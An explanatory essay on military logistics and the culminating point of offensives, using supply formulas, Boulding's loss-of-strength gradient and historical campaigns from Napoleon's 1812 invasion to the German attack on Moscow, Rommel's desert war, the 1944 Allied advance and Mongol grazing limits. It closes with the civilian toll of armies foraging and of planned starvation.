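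The truck formula also works for wagons and shows why nothing else could have done this job. If each wagon carried two tons and covered twenty miles a day, moving 1,600 tons a day over 473 miles would have taken about 37,800 wagons and, at six mules to a wagon, some 227,000 mules. By Devereaux's feeding figures, the mules would have eaten more than the wagons carried unless they could graze.

But one person with simple tools could break the track in a minute. The Union army garrisoned every important bridge along the line and also needed crews to repair the track. Beyond the railhead, it still depended on wagons.

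In the truck formula, *d* is the distance from the railhead, so an army can go much further if the railhead follows it. In the example, an army advancing 25 km a day from the railhead stalls after ten days. If crews extend the railway by 15 km a day, roughly the rate the Red Army managed on its way to Warsaw in 1920, the gap grows by only 10 km a day, and the army stalls after 25 days, 625 km from its start. This works only if there are enough trains to use the new track.

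Water transport is cheaper still for heavy goods. Davie quotes Adam Smith's comparison of sea and road transport between London and Edinburgh in the eighteenth century. In about six weeks, a ship with a crew of six or eight could carry 200 tons each way. Doing the same by road took fifty wagons, a hundred men and four hundred horses. An army across an ocean may therefore be easier to supply than one a few hundred kilometres inland, as long as it holds a port. Beyond the port, its supplies have to travel by road or rail.

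Better transport did not permanently free armies from the limit, because their need for supplies grew too. Devereaux points out that armies with railways adopted machine guns and artillery that fired huge amounts of ammunition, and later tanks and trucks that needed fuel and parts.

### Boulding's gradient

In Kenneth Boulding's 1962 model, a state's strength falls in a straight line with distance from home, and the slope of that line is the loss-of-strength gradient. Boulding summarised this as "the further, the weaker" (quoted in Pickering 2012, *Proximity, maps and conflict*). The model does not include trucks or tonnes of supplies.

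Suppose two states have home strengths of 100 and 60, their capitals are 1,500 km apart, and each loses 4 points of strength for every 100 km. The two sides are equal 1,250 km from the stronger capital. The stronger side has lost 50 points by then and has 50 left, while the weaker side has come 250 km from home and also has 50. Each side is the stronger one on its own side of that line. In general, if the home strengths are *A* and *B*, the distance between the capitals is *D* and both sides lose *g* points per kilometre, the balance lies at

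*D*/2 + (*A* − *B*)/(2*g*)

kilometres from the stronger capital.

If both sides lose only 2.5 points per 100 km, the stronger side still has 62.5 points when it reaches the enemy's capital, where the weaker side has 60. The weaker side no longer has the advantage anywhere between the capitals, so its rival can conquer it. In Boulding's terms, the weaker state is no longer "unconditionally viable".

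| Points lost per 100 km | Distance from the stronger capital to the balance (km) | Stronger side's strength at the weaker capital |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,083 | 10 |
| 4 | 1,250 | 40 |
| 3 | 1,417 | 55 |
| 2.5 | No balance | 62.5 |

The weaker state keeps some territory, even if only a strip around its capital, as long as the gradient is above (*A* − *B*)/*D*, which here is about 2.7 points per 100 km. Below that threshold, the stronger side can take everything. In this model, a modest improvement in transport that lowers the gradient from 3 points to 2.5 is therefore enough to turn a stable boundary into total conquest.

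The defender's own gradient does not affect this threshold, because a state defending its capital has no distance to cover. Better trucks would help the weaker side fight farther from home, but they would not save its capital. To do that, it must become stronger at home or make the attacker lose more strength on the way. Near the threshold, a small change on either side can decide whether the weaker state survives. If the attacker arrives with 62.5 points, for example, raising home strength from 60 to 63 is enough.

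An attacker can also start closer. *Risk Distance* (Demarest, Welch and Bartles, 2016) describes how Boulding used his diagram to compare American and Soviet power. He thought the United States would gain more by keeping forces in Europe than by increasing its total strength. In the example with the 4-point gradient, the stronger side has 60 points left after 1,000 km. If it spent years stocking a base there to support 80 points, it could reach the weaker side's capital, 500 km further on, with 60 points, equal to the defender's strength. A force that could make its own replacements at such a base would lose less strength with distance from home.

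Demarest and colleagues also say that in Boulding's diagram the weaker side could push the balance back towards its rival even if the rival had added more strength. That can't happen if the gradients stay the same, because the balance then depends on the difference between the two home strengths. It could happen if the rival's extra forces were harder to supply and so made its gradient steeper.

Boulding's straight line is a simplification. In the truck example, the army gets all the supplies it needs up to 250 km, five-sixths of them at 300 km, and half at 500 km. If its strength depended only on supply, it would lose nothing at first and then decline quickly, so a commander who judged the next 200 km by the last 200 would be badly misled.

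Measuring strength and distance for real states is harder still. Pickering notes that Boulding thought measuring strength was difficult but possible in 1962, but "virtually impossible" by 1989. Distance is also hard to define. Washington and Mexico City are about 3,000 km apart, but the United States and Mexico share a border. An attack might start from a capital or a border base, and aim at a border province or the other capital. Pickering calculated ten distances for each pair of states so that researchers testing the gradient against records of wars could choose the one that fitted their theory.

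### What the models leave out

Neither model includes terrain, which affects how much a vehicle can carry and how far it can go in a day. According to figures that Davie collected for American mule wagons in 1865, a wagon carried 1,820 kg and covered 45 km a day on good roads, but only 910 kg and 34 km in wild country. Together these changes cut deliveries by more than 60 percent. Demarest and colleagues therefore distinguish distance on a map from "cost distance", the time and money it takes to move people and things between two places.

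The models also omit the garrisons an attacker has to leave behind. Suppose the stronger side in Boulding's model loses 2.5 points per 100 km in transit, which is low enough for total conquest, but also has to leave 1 point behind for every 100 km it occupies. It would then reach the enemy's capital with 47.5 points instead of 62.5. There would again be a point of equal strength, about 1,290 km from the stronger side's capital, and the weaker state would survive.

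Resolve also matters, but neither formula includes it. A government may surrender while its capital is still out of reach, or fight on after losing it. Attackers also differ in how much danger they will accept. Demarest and colleagues use "risk distance" for the point beyond which continuing seems imprudent or self-destructive. It resembles Clausewitz's culminating point but depends on what the commander believes.

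The enemy's response may upset the calculation most. A defender can blow up bridges, raid convoys and strip the countryside of food, all of which make the attacker lose strength faster with distance. It can also retreat, so the attacker has further to go. Boulding's model assumes that the weaker state has a fixed home to defend, but the steppe nomads in Chase's history had none. To force them to submit, an invader had to capture or destroy their flocks, which they kept far out on the steppe and could move.

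## Offensives that outran their supplies, from 1812 to 1944

Historians disagree about how much armies before the railway depended on supplies from home. In *Supplying War* (1977), Martin van Creveld argued that most hardly did. Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld’s “Supplying War”* explains that he thought such armies could easily carry their own ammunition. In the war of 1870–71 the Prussians used 56 rifle rounds per infantryman and 199 rounds per gun, less than they had taken at the start. Such armies mainly needed food and fodder, which they could find locally as long as they kept moving and were not too large. They ran short when a siege or an enemy army held them in one place until they had used up the food and fodder there.

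By 1914 armies needed a constant flow of shells, spare parts and replacement equipment, and later they also needed fuel. The countryside could not provide these supplies. Armies still took much of their food from the land, but they struggled as they moved away from their railways. If van Creveld is right, distance from home did not tightly limit most armies until the twentieth century.

The historian John Lynn replied in *Feeding Mars* that earlier armies had depended on magazines too, partly because villages had too few ovens to bake an army's bread. *Supplying War – 40th Anniversary*, an essay on H.G.W. Davie's website, answers that armies set up their own field ovens a march or two behind the troops, and that the flour could have come from nearby towns. The essay also corrects Lynn's figures for fodder. After the harvest, an army with 90,000 soldiers and camp followers and 40,000 horses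 needed about 225,000 pounds of food and 800,000 pounds of fodder a day. If it gathered the fodder within 5 miles and hauled the food 50 miles from a magazine, nearly three quarters of the transport effort went to the food, which was less than a quarter of the weight.

An army that could get its bread nearby avoided most of its hauling. The essay concludes that van Creveld overstated local requisitioning, that Lynn understated the effort of moving flour, and that armies took supplies from wherever it was easiest. How far they could advance therefore depended largely on how much food the country ahead produced.

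### Russia, 1812

Napoleon expected western Russia to be too poor to feed his army, so he prepared to bring food with him. His depots around Danzig were to hold enough for 400,000 men for fifty days, and wagon battalions were to carry about three weeks' supply behind the troops. The army crossed the Niemen, on the Russian frontier, in late June and entered Moscow on 14 September, after advancing about 900 kilometres.

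The horses failed first. Book and Sword notes that in van Creveld's case studies horses tend to sicken or starve before soldiers do. In Lithuania thousands of horses died within days from cold rain, hard marching and unripe fodder. The heavy wagons stuck in the mud, and the bread fell behind the columns. Soldiers left the ranks to look for food, and many never came back. Dysentery and typhus spread among the rest.

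A famous 1869 map by Charles Joseph Minard, a retired French engineer, shows the losses as a band that narrows as the army shrinks.

| Place and time | Men, according to Minard |
|---|---|
| The Niemen, June | 422,000 |
| Vitebsk, late July | 175,000 |
| Smolensk, August | 145,000 |
| Moscow, September | 100,000 |
| West of the Berezina, late November | 28,000 |
| The Niemen again, December | 10,000 |

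About 82,000 of the men missing at Vitebsk had gone to cover the army's northern flank. The other 165,000 or so dropped out in about five weeks without a major battle. Some were in garrisons, but hunger, sickness and desertion account for most of them. The army lost roughly 30,000 more men at the battle of Borodino, shortly before it reached Moscow.

Minard's numbers are approximate. He compiled them more than fifty years after the campaign from histories, memoirs and an army pharmacist's diary. His map does not separate the dead from prisoners, deserters and garrisons, and it leaves out many of the reinforcements who followed. He also drew two forces that had marched separately as if they had been with the main army all along, to make the decline easier to see. Of the 10,000 men who came back across the Niemen, 6,000 had served on the northern flank and never reached Moscow. But only enormous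 errors would change the main conclusion that the army had shrunk to a fraction of its size before the cold began.

Wagons could not have brought enough food from the Niemen to keep Napoleon's army in Moscow. At 1.4 kg each, 100,000 men eat 140 tonnes a day. A wagon covering 30 km a day would have taken sixty days for the round trip, and its horses and driver would have eaten about 60 percent of a one-tonne load even with good grazing. The army would have needed about 21,000 wagons to feed its men, and more to carry fodder for its own horses.

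Napoleon waited five weeks in Moscow for a peace offer that never came, and left on 19 October. In van Creveld's account, hungry armies usually pressed on into country they had not yet stripped of food. Napoleon tried this by turning south, but after the fighting at Maloyaroslavets he went back along the road his army had already stripped. Hunger, cold and the Russian pursuit destroyed most of his remaining army.

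This campaign only partly fits either historian's account. The army kept moving, as van Creveld's model requires, but starved because it was too big for the country to feed. It had the well-stocked magazines that Lynn emphasises, but its wagons could not bring the food forward.

### The Soviet Union, 1941

Germany planned its invasion of the Soviet Union as a short war. Franz Halder, chief of the army's general staff, recorded in his diary a force of 141 divisions and 3.2 million men, with about 500,000 motor vehicles and 640,000 horses. The CIA's *The Eastern Front at the Turning Point* collects these figures.

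The German supply plan relied on trucks first and railways later. Davie (2017), in *The Influence of Railways on Military Operations in the Russo-German War 1941–1945*, describes how the Germans enlarged their long-distance truck fleet from 19,000 to 60,000 tonnes of capacity. The trucks were to supply a first battle near the frontier while railway troops extended the line to new depots around Minsk. From there, the trucks would supply a second battle near Smolensk.

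Davie calculates that the fleet could deliver the armies' daily requirement of 32,000 tonnes as far as 300 km from the depots. By the truck formula, the trucks would have had to average about 320 km a day to do this, including the empty return trip. At 150 km a day, their reach would fall to about 140 km.

The plan gave each of the three army groups 24 trains a day. That covered fuel, ammunition and some of the food and fodder, but no replacement men, horses or equipment. Later in the war, an army group needed 75 trains a day for normal operations.

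In Germany's 1941 invasion of the Soviet Union, Army Group Centre, which was to advance towards Moscow, covered up to 285 miles in less than two weeks. On 3 July Franz Halder, the chief of the army's general staff, thought Germany had very likely already won the campaign, according to *The Blitzkrieg*, a chapter of the US Army's history of the eastern front. A week later he noted that a quarter of the heavy truck capacity was out of action.

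The railways could not make up the difference for long. By November Army Group Centre needed at least 32 trains a day.

| Period in 1941 | Trains a day to Army Group Centre |
|---|---|
| Mid-July | about 14 |
| 6–15 August | about 23 |
| Early September | 29 |
| Early November | about 16 |
| Late November | 31 |

The figure for late November overstates the recovery, because six or seven of those trains stopped short of the main bases at Smolensk and Gomel. Fuel was short even before the final attack on Moscow. In late September, Halder expected 26 fuel trains a day for the whole front, which needed 30.

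That attack, Operation Typhoon, began on 2 October. The Germans counted more than 750,000 prisoners from the encirclements around Vyazma and Bryansk. Then rain and snow turned the roads to mud. Leading divisions stretched out over 25 to 30 miles of road, and infantry sometimes overtook the tanks. By the end of the month the centre of the army group had stopped 35 miles from Moscow.

On 13 November Halder met the army groups' chiefs of staff at Orsha to decide whether to continue the offensive. Casualties had reached 686,000, or 20 percent of all the men sent to the front since June. Only a third of the motor vehicles were fully serviceable, and another third were worn out or beyond repair. Panzer divisions had 35 percent of their original tanks. The army's high command rated its 136 divisions in the east as equal to 83 at full strength.

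Winter clothing stayed in storage because the railways could bring it forward only by cutting off other supplies, and ammunition, fuel and rations came first. This made some sense if one more attack could take Moscow before the worst of the winter, but it left the troops badly exposed if the attack failed. Well into the winter, the armies had still issued less than a third of the clothing because they could not get it from the railheads to the front.

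The offensive resumed in mid-November on frozen ground. *To Moscow*, the next chapter of the US Army history, describes how one panzer division reached the Moscow–Volga Canal on 27 November while another came almost to a standstill 12 miles north of the city. Some regiments had only four or five hundred men, with first lieutenants in command. Field Marshal Fedor von Bock, who commanded the army group, sent in his last reserve, one battalion.

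In the south, the Germans took Rostov on 21 November with two worn-out divisions that were short of everything from socks to antifreeze. The Red Army forced them out a week later, and they began withdrawing 45 miles to a river line. On 5 December the Soviets also attacked in front of Moscow, and over the winter they drove Army Group Centre back well over 100 km in places.

### Why the Germans failed at Moscow

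Van Creveld blamed the German supply crisis mainly on the Soviet railway gauge, which was wider than Germany's. German trains could not use the track until crews moved the rails closer together. Davie (2024), in *A Response to ‘Russia’s Iron Horse and its Logistic Limitation’*, disagrees. By 8 August German crews had converted more than 16,000 km of track, and by the end of the month standard-gauge trains were unloading at Smolensk. Nor did conversion have to be slow, since American crews had converted 18,500 km of track in the southern states in 36 hours in 1886.

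Davie blames unrepaired signals and engine sheds, and a campaign that lasted much longer than planned. The railway troops concentrated on keeping within seven days of the advancing armies, so they left the signals, telephones and engine sheds to organisations short of staff and equipment. A line without signals can safely carry far fewer trains. German engines stood in the open for lack of sheds and broke down, and by February 1942 at least 70 percent were out of service. The army also caused some of the problems itself, as Army Group Centre's transport officer realised only in August that he could not get his 24 trains a day unless someone unloaded them promptly on arrival.

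The wider Soviet gauge still mattered because it stopped the Germans from using their own engines straight away. They had counted on capturing Soviet ones, but the chiefs of staff at Orsha reported that they had taken only 500 locomotives and 21,000 wagons, barely a tenth of what they needed. Both gauges were still in use in December.

Soviet railway workers caused much of the shortage by driving their engines east and wrecking the depots. At Odessa they laid track in a floating dock, filled it with locomotives and towed it out to sea. According to Davie's 2017 article, each depot they destroyed denied the Germans about 100 km of working line. This makes it hard to separate the effects of supply from those of enemy resistance.

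After the war, German generals argued that they failed to take Moscow because Hitler delayed the attack by sending much of Army Group Centre's armour south into Ukraine in August 1941. *The Logistics of Barbarossa (or lack of it)*, a discussion on the Axis History Forum, quotes a version of this argument based on supply. According to this version, the army group was getting about 24 trains a day by 13 August, up from 14 a month earlier, so it could have built up stocks and attacked Moscow soon afterwards.

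But the original allowance of 24 trains left out replacements, and Davie concludes that even after more than a month's pause there were not enough supplies to carry the units to Moscow. An attack in August would also have left a large Soviet force on Army Group Centre's southern flank. The Germans destroyed that force near Kiev in September and counted 665,000 prisoners. The diversion south delayed the advance on Moscow, but it removed the threat to the flank.

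Stahel, in *The Battle for Moscow*, argues that the city's fall was "never seriously in question" in November. The offensive had already stalled at the end of October, and the Germans never came close to encircling the city. The Soviet command held back five reserve armies and would have used them sooner if the Germans had done better. Stahel also thinks the generals made the battle look like a near miss in their memoirs to play down their responsibility for continuing it. Other historians think the battle was closer. Richard Overy, whom Stahel quotes, writes that the Soviets held the line "by the finest of margins".

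The Germans badly underestimated Soviet reserves. At Orsha they credited the Red Army with 160 divisions and 40 brigades, but by 1 December it had 279 divisions and 93 brigades. Better trains and more trucks would have brought the Germans to Moscow sooner and with more working tanks, but Germany did not have the men to replace most of its 686,000 casualties. The high command had known from the start that it could not sustain the invasion force beyond the end of 1941.

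Poor supply therefore did much to slow the German attack and leave the troops badly exposed when winter came. Stopping near Moscow led to a defeat because the Soviets had reserves. The main planning error was to expect the Soviet Union to collapse within months. It made the other problems worse because planners expected a short war to need fewer trains, replacements and winter coats.

### North Africa, 1941 to 1942

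In February 1941 General Erwin Rommel arrived in Libya with orders to help the Italians defend the region around Tripoli. According to the wargaming site GrogHeads, a German staff study had estimated in 1940 that Libya's ports could supply no more than four mobile divisions and their aircraft. Vannoy reports that Tripoli, the main port, could handle five cargo ships or four troop transports at a time.

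Beyond Tripoli, the army depended on a single all-weather road along the coast. The Italians had built short railways from Tripoli and Benghazi but had never joined them, and the Benghazi line stopped 375 miles short of Egypt. The Germans hired 1,400 Vichy French trucks and drivers to help carry supplies.

Rommel drove the British back to the Egyptian frontier in April 1941 but failed to take the port of Tobruk. A British offensive that winter pushed him back to where he had started. He attacked again in January 1942, captured Tobruk in June with large stocks of supplies, and crossed into Egypt. By early July he had stalled at El Alamein, roughly 1,400 miles by road from Tripoli. A truck averaging 200 km a day would have taken 22 to 23 days for the round trip, so each tonne delivered per day would have required about 23 tonnes of truck capacity, compared with three for Patton's army in 1944.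 Ships could shorten the haul by unloading further east, but the ports there were small and closer to British aircraft.

Rommel's last attempt to break through failed at the end of August. The British attacked in October with far larger forces, defeated him and chased his army to Tunisia, where the remaining Axis troops in Africa surrendered in May 1943.

Rommel blamed the Italian navy for not delivering enough supplies. Many historians have instead emphasised Malta, the British island base from which aircraft and ships attacked the convoys. Schreiber, in *Rommel's Desert War*, argues that the Axis decision not to seize the island made supply precarious, though he also thinks Rommel's aims outran his resources. Van Creveld played Malta down in *Supplying War*, arguing that the Axis was short of ports, railways, trucks and even spare tyres, and that Rommel had received a generous share of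 trucks and fuel by German army standards. He seems to have given Malta more weight in an earlier article, from 1974, which Rasor, in *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography*, summarises as saying that the island played a key role and that the worst shortage was fuel.

Both explanations can be right, for different periods. The ports and the road limited how large an army the Axis could keep in Egypt even if every ship arrived, but the sinkings could decide whether a particular attack had enough fuel. Van Creveld called the loss of tankers at key moments in 1942 "fortuitous". Book and Sword points out that he was writing soon after the public learned that the British had been reading German codes, which had helped them find the ships.

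The desert war also shows that an attack can run out of strength without deciding the campaign. Von Kirchbach observes that each side can reach its culminating point several times. When one side advanced, it moved away from its base and pushed the enemy back towards theirs, so the advantage shifted to the side that had just lost.

### France, 1944

The Allies broke out of Normandy at the end of July 1944 with far more men, tanks and aircraft than the Germans. Their planners had expected to stop at the Seine and build up supplies. On 24 August Eisenhower decided to keep going. By 12 September, 98 days after the landings, his armies had reached positions that the plan had set for day 350. They had covered the last 260 days of that timetable in 19 days.

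Trucks had to carry most of the load because crews could not repair railways or lay pipelines fast enough. The Red Ball Express, a convoy system on roads reserved for it, used nearly 6,000 trucks to deliver more than 12,000 tons on its best day in August. The convoys burned about 300,000 gallons of fuel a day, three quarters of the gasoline that Patton's army needed each day. By weight, that fuel was about 7 percent of what the convoys carried on their best day, close to the 8 percent in the earlier calculation for trucks. The United States had also built too few heavy trucks, so the army wore out smaller ones on journeys they were not made for.

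The Allied advance stopped in mid-September 1944 at or near the German border. Supplies were not scarce overall, since 600,000 tons still lay in Normandy two months later. Planners had thought only twelve divisions could operate beyond the Seine, but in September the Allies were supporting sixteen there on reduced supplies.

Van Creveld concluded that detailed logistical planning had little value, since the plans failed once the fighting began. Book and Sword objects that he never says what the planners should have done instead. The forecasts were certainly too pessimistic, and their repeated failure encouraged commanders to believe that they could always overcome supply problems, but in September they were unable to do so.

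The fuel shortage was only part of the reason for the halt. The Americans had reached rougher country and the fortifications of the Siegfried Line, the weather was getting worse, and German resistance had stiffened. Lieutenant General Courtney Hodges, whose First Army was north of Patton's, was worried about supply and told his corps commanders to stop when they met strong resistance. Historians still dispute whether more fuel would have taken the Allies deep into Germany that autumn. The answer depends on how quickly the Germans could have recovered.

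During the delay, shortages of artillery ammunition slowed operations and raised casualties. The American army had not ordered enough winter clothing, partly because its leaders expected the war to end sooner, and 71,000 of its soldiers suffered trench foot or frostbite. The Germans used the time to rebuild, and in December they attacked through the Ardennes.

That counterattack is the kind of reaction Clausewitz warned of, but the Allies were strong enough to absorb it. In September they had culminated in NATO's sense but not in Clausewitz's. The port of Antwerp opened in late November and brought in more supplies than the forward depots could handle. Supply limits had delayed the Allies for months, but they crossed the Rhine in March 1945, and Germany surrendered in May.

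Germany also resumed its attack after Moscow, and in 1942 its armies reached the Volga and the Caucasus. But its army was weaker by then, and the Soviet army was growing. Halder had said at Orsha that by the next summer the Russians would have "a plus in strength and we a minus". In 1944, by contrast, the Allies could draw on American factories and training camps that Germany could not reach, while Soviet armies were attacking Germany from the east.

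The Red Army dealt with the limit by planning its halts. According to Davie, it planned offensives to last about ten days and advance about 150 km, or 300 km for a tank army. In each main sector, four groups of armies took turns, with one attacking while the others built up stocks. The sector could keep advancing even though the railways had to fill only one group's depots at a time.

Some of these offensives went much further. In January 1945 a Soviet army marched 450 km from the Vistula to the Oder, living partly on supplies from German depots it captured on the way. The Soviets also seized a working railway beyond the Vistula, with trains, and repaired the bridge leading to it in eight days instead of the expected eighteen. The Germans had little time to destroy the railway or the depots because the attack moved so fast.

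### What famous failures leave out

People study these campaigns because the attackers failed or stopped at a dramatic moment, so it is easy to overstate how much strained supply caused the outcome. Strained supply also accompanied quick victories. When Germany invaded France in 1940, it supplied its armies by truck from depots on the border, and restoring the French railways took longer than the campaign. If France had held out for a few more months, historians might now treat German logistics in 1940 as a classic blunder.

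Measuring how often supply stops an attack would require comparing failed offensives with successful ones of similar distance and difficulty, and including advances that commanders called off early. Van Creveld's seven case studies cannot support that comparison. He chose them partly because he had access to the records, and they mostly concern western European armies. Book and Sword adds that the figures in *Supplying War* merely decorate a verbal argument, so readers cannot use them to test it.

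Even with good records, historians cannot settle what stopped a particular offensive, because the causes affect one another. Nobody can rerun 1941 with the same Soviet reserves and twice as many German trains, so historians have to estimate what would have happened. These estimates can be badly wrong even when their conclusions look sensible.

In early 1942 American intelligence analysts tried to work out whether supply problems had delayed the German invasion of the Soviet Union. They had so little information that they reconstructed the campaign, division by division, from the *New York Times*. They calculated that the Germans had used about 66,000 tons of ammunition a day in the first half of August 1941, while Halder's diary implies about 8,000. They also assumed that the railways had delivered four or five times as many trains as actually ran. Because they overestimated both German needs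 and German deliveries, the errors largely cancelled out, and they correctly concluded that the Germans had suffered local and temporary shortages but no general one.

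## Cases in which supply did not limit conquest or killing

An attacker can outrun its supplies and still win if the defender collapses soon enough. Germany did this in France in 1940, and the Soviet Union did it in Manchuria in 1945.

### Defenders who collapsed first

The German offensive in the west began on 10 May 1940. By the afternoon of 14 May, three armoured divisions had crossed the Meuse. Flat country lay between them and the English Channel, which was 150 miles away according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. One of these divisions covered 56 miles on 20 May and reached Abbeville, near the coast, that evening, cutting off the Allied armies in Belgium and northern France.

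The German tanks had left most of the infantry behind, and the Allies could attack their corridor from both sides. The tanks were also wearing out, and on 23 May General Ewald von Kleist, who commanded the armoured group, reported that about half of his were out of action. The Germans then halted outside Dunkirk for about two days, partly to save the tanks for the rest of the campaign, and some 338,000 Allied soldiers escaped by sea. A defender with strong reserves might have used that pause to cut the corridor, but the French had few left. Germany attacked southwards on 5 June, and France signed an armistice on 22 June, just over six weeks after the fighting began.

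Germany ended the 1940 campaign in France with plenty of fuel. According to *Oil & War*, its forces had used about 12 million barrels of fuel and lubricants since invading Poland, an average of 40,000 a day. They captured seven million barrels in France and the other countries they overran, enough for almost six months at that rate. By that summer, half the German infantry divisions were also using captured trucks.

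The abundance was temporary because German-controlled Europe produced too little oil to replace the captured fuel, and the British blockade kept out shipments from overseas. Germany came to depend on Soviet oil, and a year later it invaded the Soviet Union. The captured fuel also did not get the German army across the Channel, because crossing required ships and control of the air.

In Manchuria, the attackers ran short of supplies while they were still advancing. Shortly after midnight on 9 August 1945, more than 1.5 million Soviet soldiers attacked Japan's Kwantung Army from three sides. Glantz estimates in *August Storm* (1983) that they crushed it in about seven days. The Soviet 39th Army crossed the Grand Khingan Mountains, which the Japanese had thought impassable for a large force, and averaged 40 km a day, at least four times the pace Triandafillov had planned for a pursuit.

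Its tanks used far more fuel in the mountains than planned, and from the fourth day the army was constantly short of fuel. It kept going on captured Japanese aviation fuel and fuel delivered by air. Most of its artillery fell well behind. The blog Tank Archives (2023) describes how the 6th Guards Tank Army, which crossed the same range, also lost time to breakdowns and fuel shortages.

In the northeast, floods and marshes blocked the roads, so the Soviet 15th Army relied on a river flotilla. The army advanced 210 km in seven days. In nine days the ships carried 91,000 men and 28,000 tons of supplies across the Amur, or about 3,100 tons a day.

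A tank force short of fuel and without most of its guns would have been vulnerable to a serious counterattack, but the Japanese could not organise one. They had sent many of their best units to other fronts and left some of the Soviet routes almost undefended. Japan also announced its surrender on 15 August, after two atomic bombs and the Soviet attack. Nobody can tell how much further the Soviets could have gone against an enemy that kept fighting.

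Both victories fit Clausewitz's exception, in which the enemy collapses before the attacker's superiority runs out. Germany counted on the Soviet Union collapsing this way in 1941, but it did not.

### Armies that fed on the country they crossed

How far a foraging army could go depended on the food within reach of each day's march. *Collections* works through an example with 19,200 soldiers, 4,000 servants and other non-combatants, and 9,800 animals, which together need about 62 tonnes of food and hard fodder a day. The army marches 12 miles a day and gathers supplies for ten miles on either side, so it covers 240 square miles a day. Just after the harvest, the countryside holds about 250 kg of food per inhabitant, and an army on the move might find a tenth of it. The army therefore has to cover an area with about 2,500 inhabitants each day, or about ten per square mile.

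| Soldiers | Season | People per square mile needed |
|---|---|---|
| 19,200 | Just after the harvest | 10 |
| 19,200 | October | 15 |
| 19,200 | Building up stocks for winter | 20–25 |
| 38,400 | Just after the harvest | 20 |
| 38,400 | Building up stocks for winter | about 40 |

Before industrialisation, most of rural Europe had 25 to 50 people per square mile, which was enough for a smaller army to go almost anywhere in summer. A larger one had to avoid thinly settled country or split up for the winter, and both had to keep moving.

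William Tecumseh Sherman's march through Georgia in 1864 shows how a commander could work within these limits. He had needed the long railway from Louisville to take Atlanta. In mid-November he wrecked the tracks around the city and set out for the coast with about 62,000 men, twenty days' rations and a herd of cattle. He had studied census returns to find the counties with the most crops and livestock.

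Sherman's columns spread over a front up to 60 miles wide. At the rates in the example above, an army of that size would need about 33 people per square mile on a 20-mile front, but only 11 on a 60-mile front. Georgia had about 18 in 1860. The estimate is rough, since farms in Georgia differed from those of medieval Europe, but it suggests that the army could live off the state only by spreading out. It also helped that farmers had just brought in the corn. By its own count, the army took some 13,000 cattle and about 20 million pounds of corn and fodder.

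Sherman could safely spread out his columns because the main Confederate army had gone to Tennessee, where he had left other troops to deal with it. If a large army had been nearby, he would have had to keep his columns closer together and would have found less food.

Sherman's army reached the defences of Savannah on 10 December, after nearly 300 miles. Once it stopped, it needed a supply line again, because bread ran short and the soldiers were living largely on rice from nearby plantations. On 13 December they stormed Fort McAllister, which opened a river to Union supply ships after about a month without a supply line. The city fell a week later.

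Sherman also held very little of the territory he had crossed, since the Confederates could return as soon as his columns had passed. The march was meant to destroy railways, stores and confidence in the Confederate government. Sherman estimated the damage at $100 million and thought only a fifth of it had directly benefited his army.

### Grass and the Mongol retreat from Hungary

Mongol armies grazed their horses on grass, so they did not have to harvest fodder or haul it in wagons. Each rider brought several horses, often three to five, and changed mounts so that none carried him every day. The herd also fed the riders, which let the Mongols campaign across thousands of kilometres of steppe. But the horses needed a great deal of pasture, and the armies had to keep moving to find more.

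Supply limits became important for the Mongols where the steppe ended. They invaded Hungary in the spring of 1241 and destroyed the royal army at Mohi in April. They crossed the frozen Danube the following winter and left in the spring of 1242.

The historian Denis Sinor argued in "Horse and Pasture in Inner Asian History" (1972) that the Hungarian plain was too small to feed the Mongols' herds. He estimated the plain's area at about 42,000 square kilometres and assumed that each animal needed 25 acres (ten hectares) of pasture for a year. The plain could therefore feed about 415,000 animals, enough for 83,000 riders with five horses each, or fewer if cattle and sheep shared the grass. Sinor thought the invading army had more than 100,000 men.

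These figures are uncertain because nobody knows how many Mongols came or how many horses each had. Ten hectares is also a lot of land for one horse unless the grass is poor. If five were enough, the plain could have fed the horses of 166,000 riders. The Mongols also had food from the harvest of 1241, which they made Hungarian peasants bring in. They left in spring, when the grass was starting to grow again.

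An older explanation is that the princes went home because the Great Khan Ögedei died in December 1241. A papal envoy, John of Plano Carpini, reported this a few years later. But the Persian historian Rashid al-Din wrote that they turned back before they heard of his death, and their commander, Batu, went back only as far as the Volga. Other historians emphasise the stone castles and walled towns that the Mongols had failed to take.

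Ulf Büntgen and Nicola Di Cosmo revived the pasture argument in 2016 with evidence from tree rings. They found that early 1242 was cold and wet, and suggested that marshy ground had reduced grazing and made it hard for horsemen to move. Zsolt Pinke and colleagues replied in "Climate of Doubt" (2017) that the evidence from Hungary did not support this explanation.

Lack of pasture is probably a better explanation for why the Mongols could not keep a very large army in Hungary for years than for why they left that spring. The evidence that pasture limited the Mongols is firmer for Syria. In a 1262 letter to Louis IX of France, the Mongol ruler Hülegü said he had withdrawn most of his army two years earlier because it had used up the food and pasture.

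Lack of grass did not always stop the Mongols. They conquered southern China, a land of rivers, rice fields and walled cities, but it took them until 1279. They used infantry, engineers and ships from countries they had already conquered, and supplies from northern China. Past the edge of the steppe, they increasingly had to fight and feed their armies as settled states did.

### When armies take the food

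Foraging moves the shortage from the army to the people in its path. A village of 200 people might have 70,000 daily rations of grain after the harvest, enough to feed 10,000 soldiers for a week. *Collections* explains that a marching army usually finds only 5 to 15 percent of the food in the surrounding area. The army may still take nearly everything from the villages it searches thoroughly.

Families who lost their seed grain and animals could starve long after the soldiers had gone. Soldiers also tortured and killed peasants to make them reveal hidden food, and they commonly raped the women they captured. Villagers survived by hiding grain and fleeing to the woods, but an army short of supplies had more reason to search thoroughly. It usually took several years of repeated campaigns to empty a region.

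Deaths from hunger are hard to count separately because hunger, disease and flight usually occur together. The estimates below therefore include deaths from causes other than foraging by armies or deliberate starvation.

| Case | Estimated deaths | Who is included |
|---|---|---|
| Mongol invasion of Hungary, 1241–42 | 15–50 percent of the population | Massacre, and the famine that followed |
| Thirty Years' War, 1618–48 | 4.5–8 million | Soldiers and civilians, mostly from disease and hunger |
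| Soviet prisoners in German hands, 1941–45 | 2.5–3.3 million | Starvation, disease, exposure and shooting |
| Siege of Leningrad, 1941–44 | 0.6–1.5 million | Civilians; the highest figures include people who died during or after evacuation |

In 1941 Germany planned mass starvation before its army crossed the Soviet border. On 2 May senior officials agreed that Germany could continue the war only if the whole army lived on Soviet food by the war's third year. They accepted that this would starve many millions of people. Herbert Backe, the leading official in the food ministry, wanted to cut the cities and the forested north off from the southern farmland. Guidelines issued three weeks later stated that tens of millions of people in those regions would die or move to Siberia.

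The policy eased the strain on the railways, because rations the army took locally did not have to come by train. It also spared food in Germany, where the leadership feared that hunger would undermine morale as it had in the First World War.

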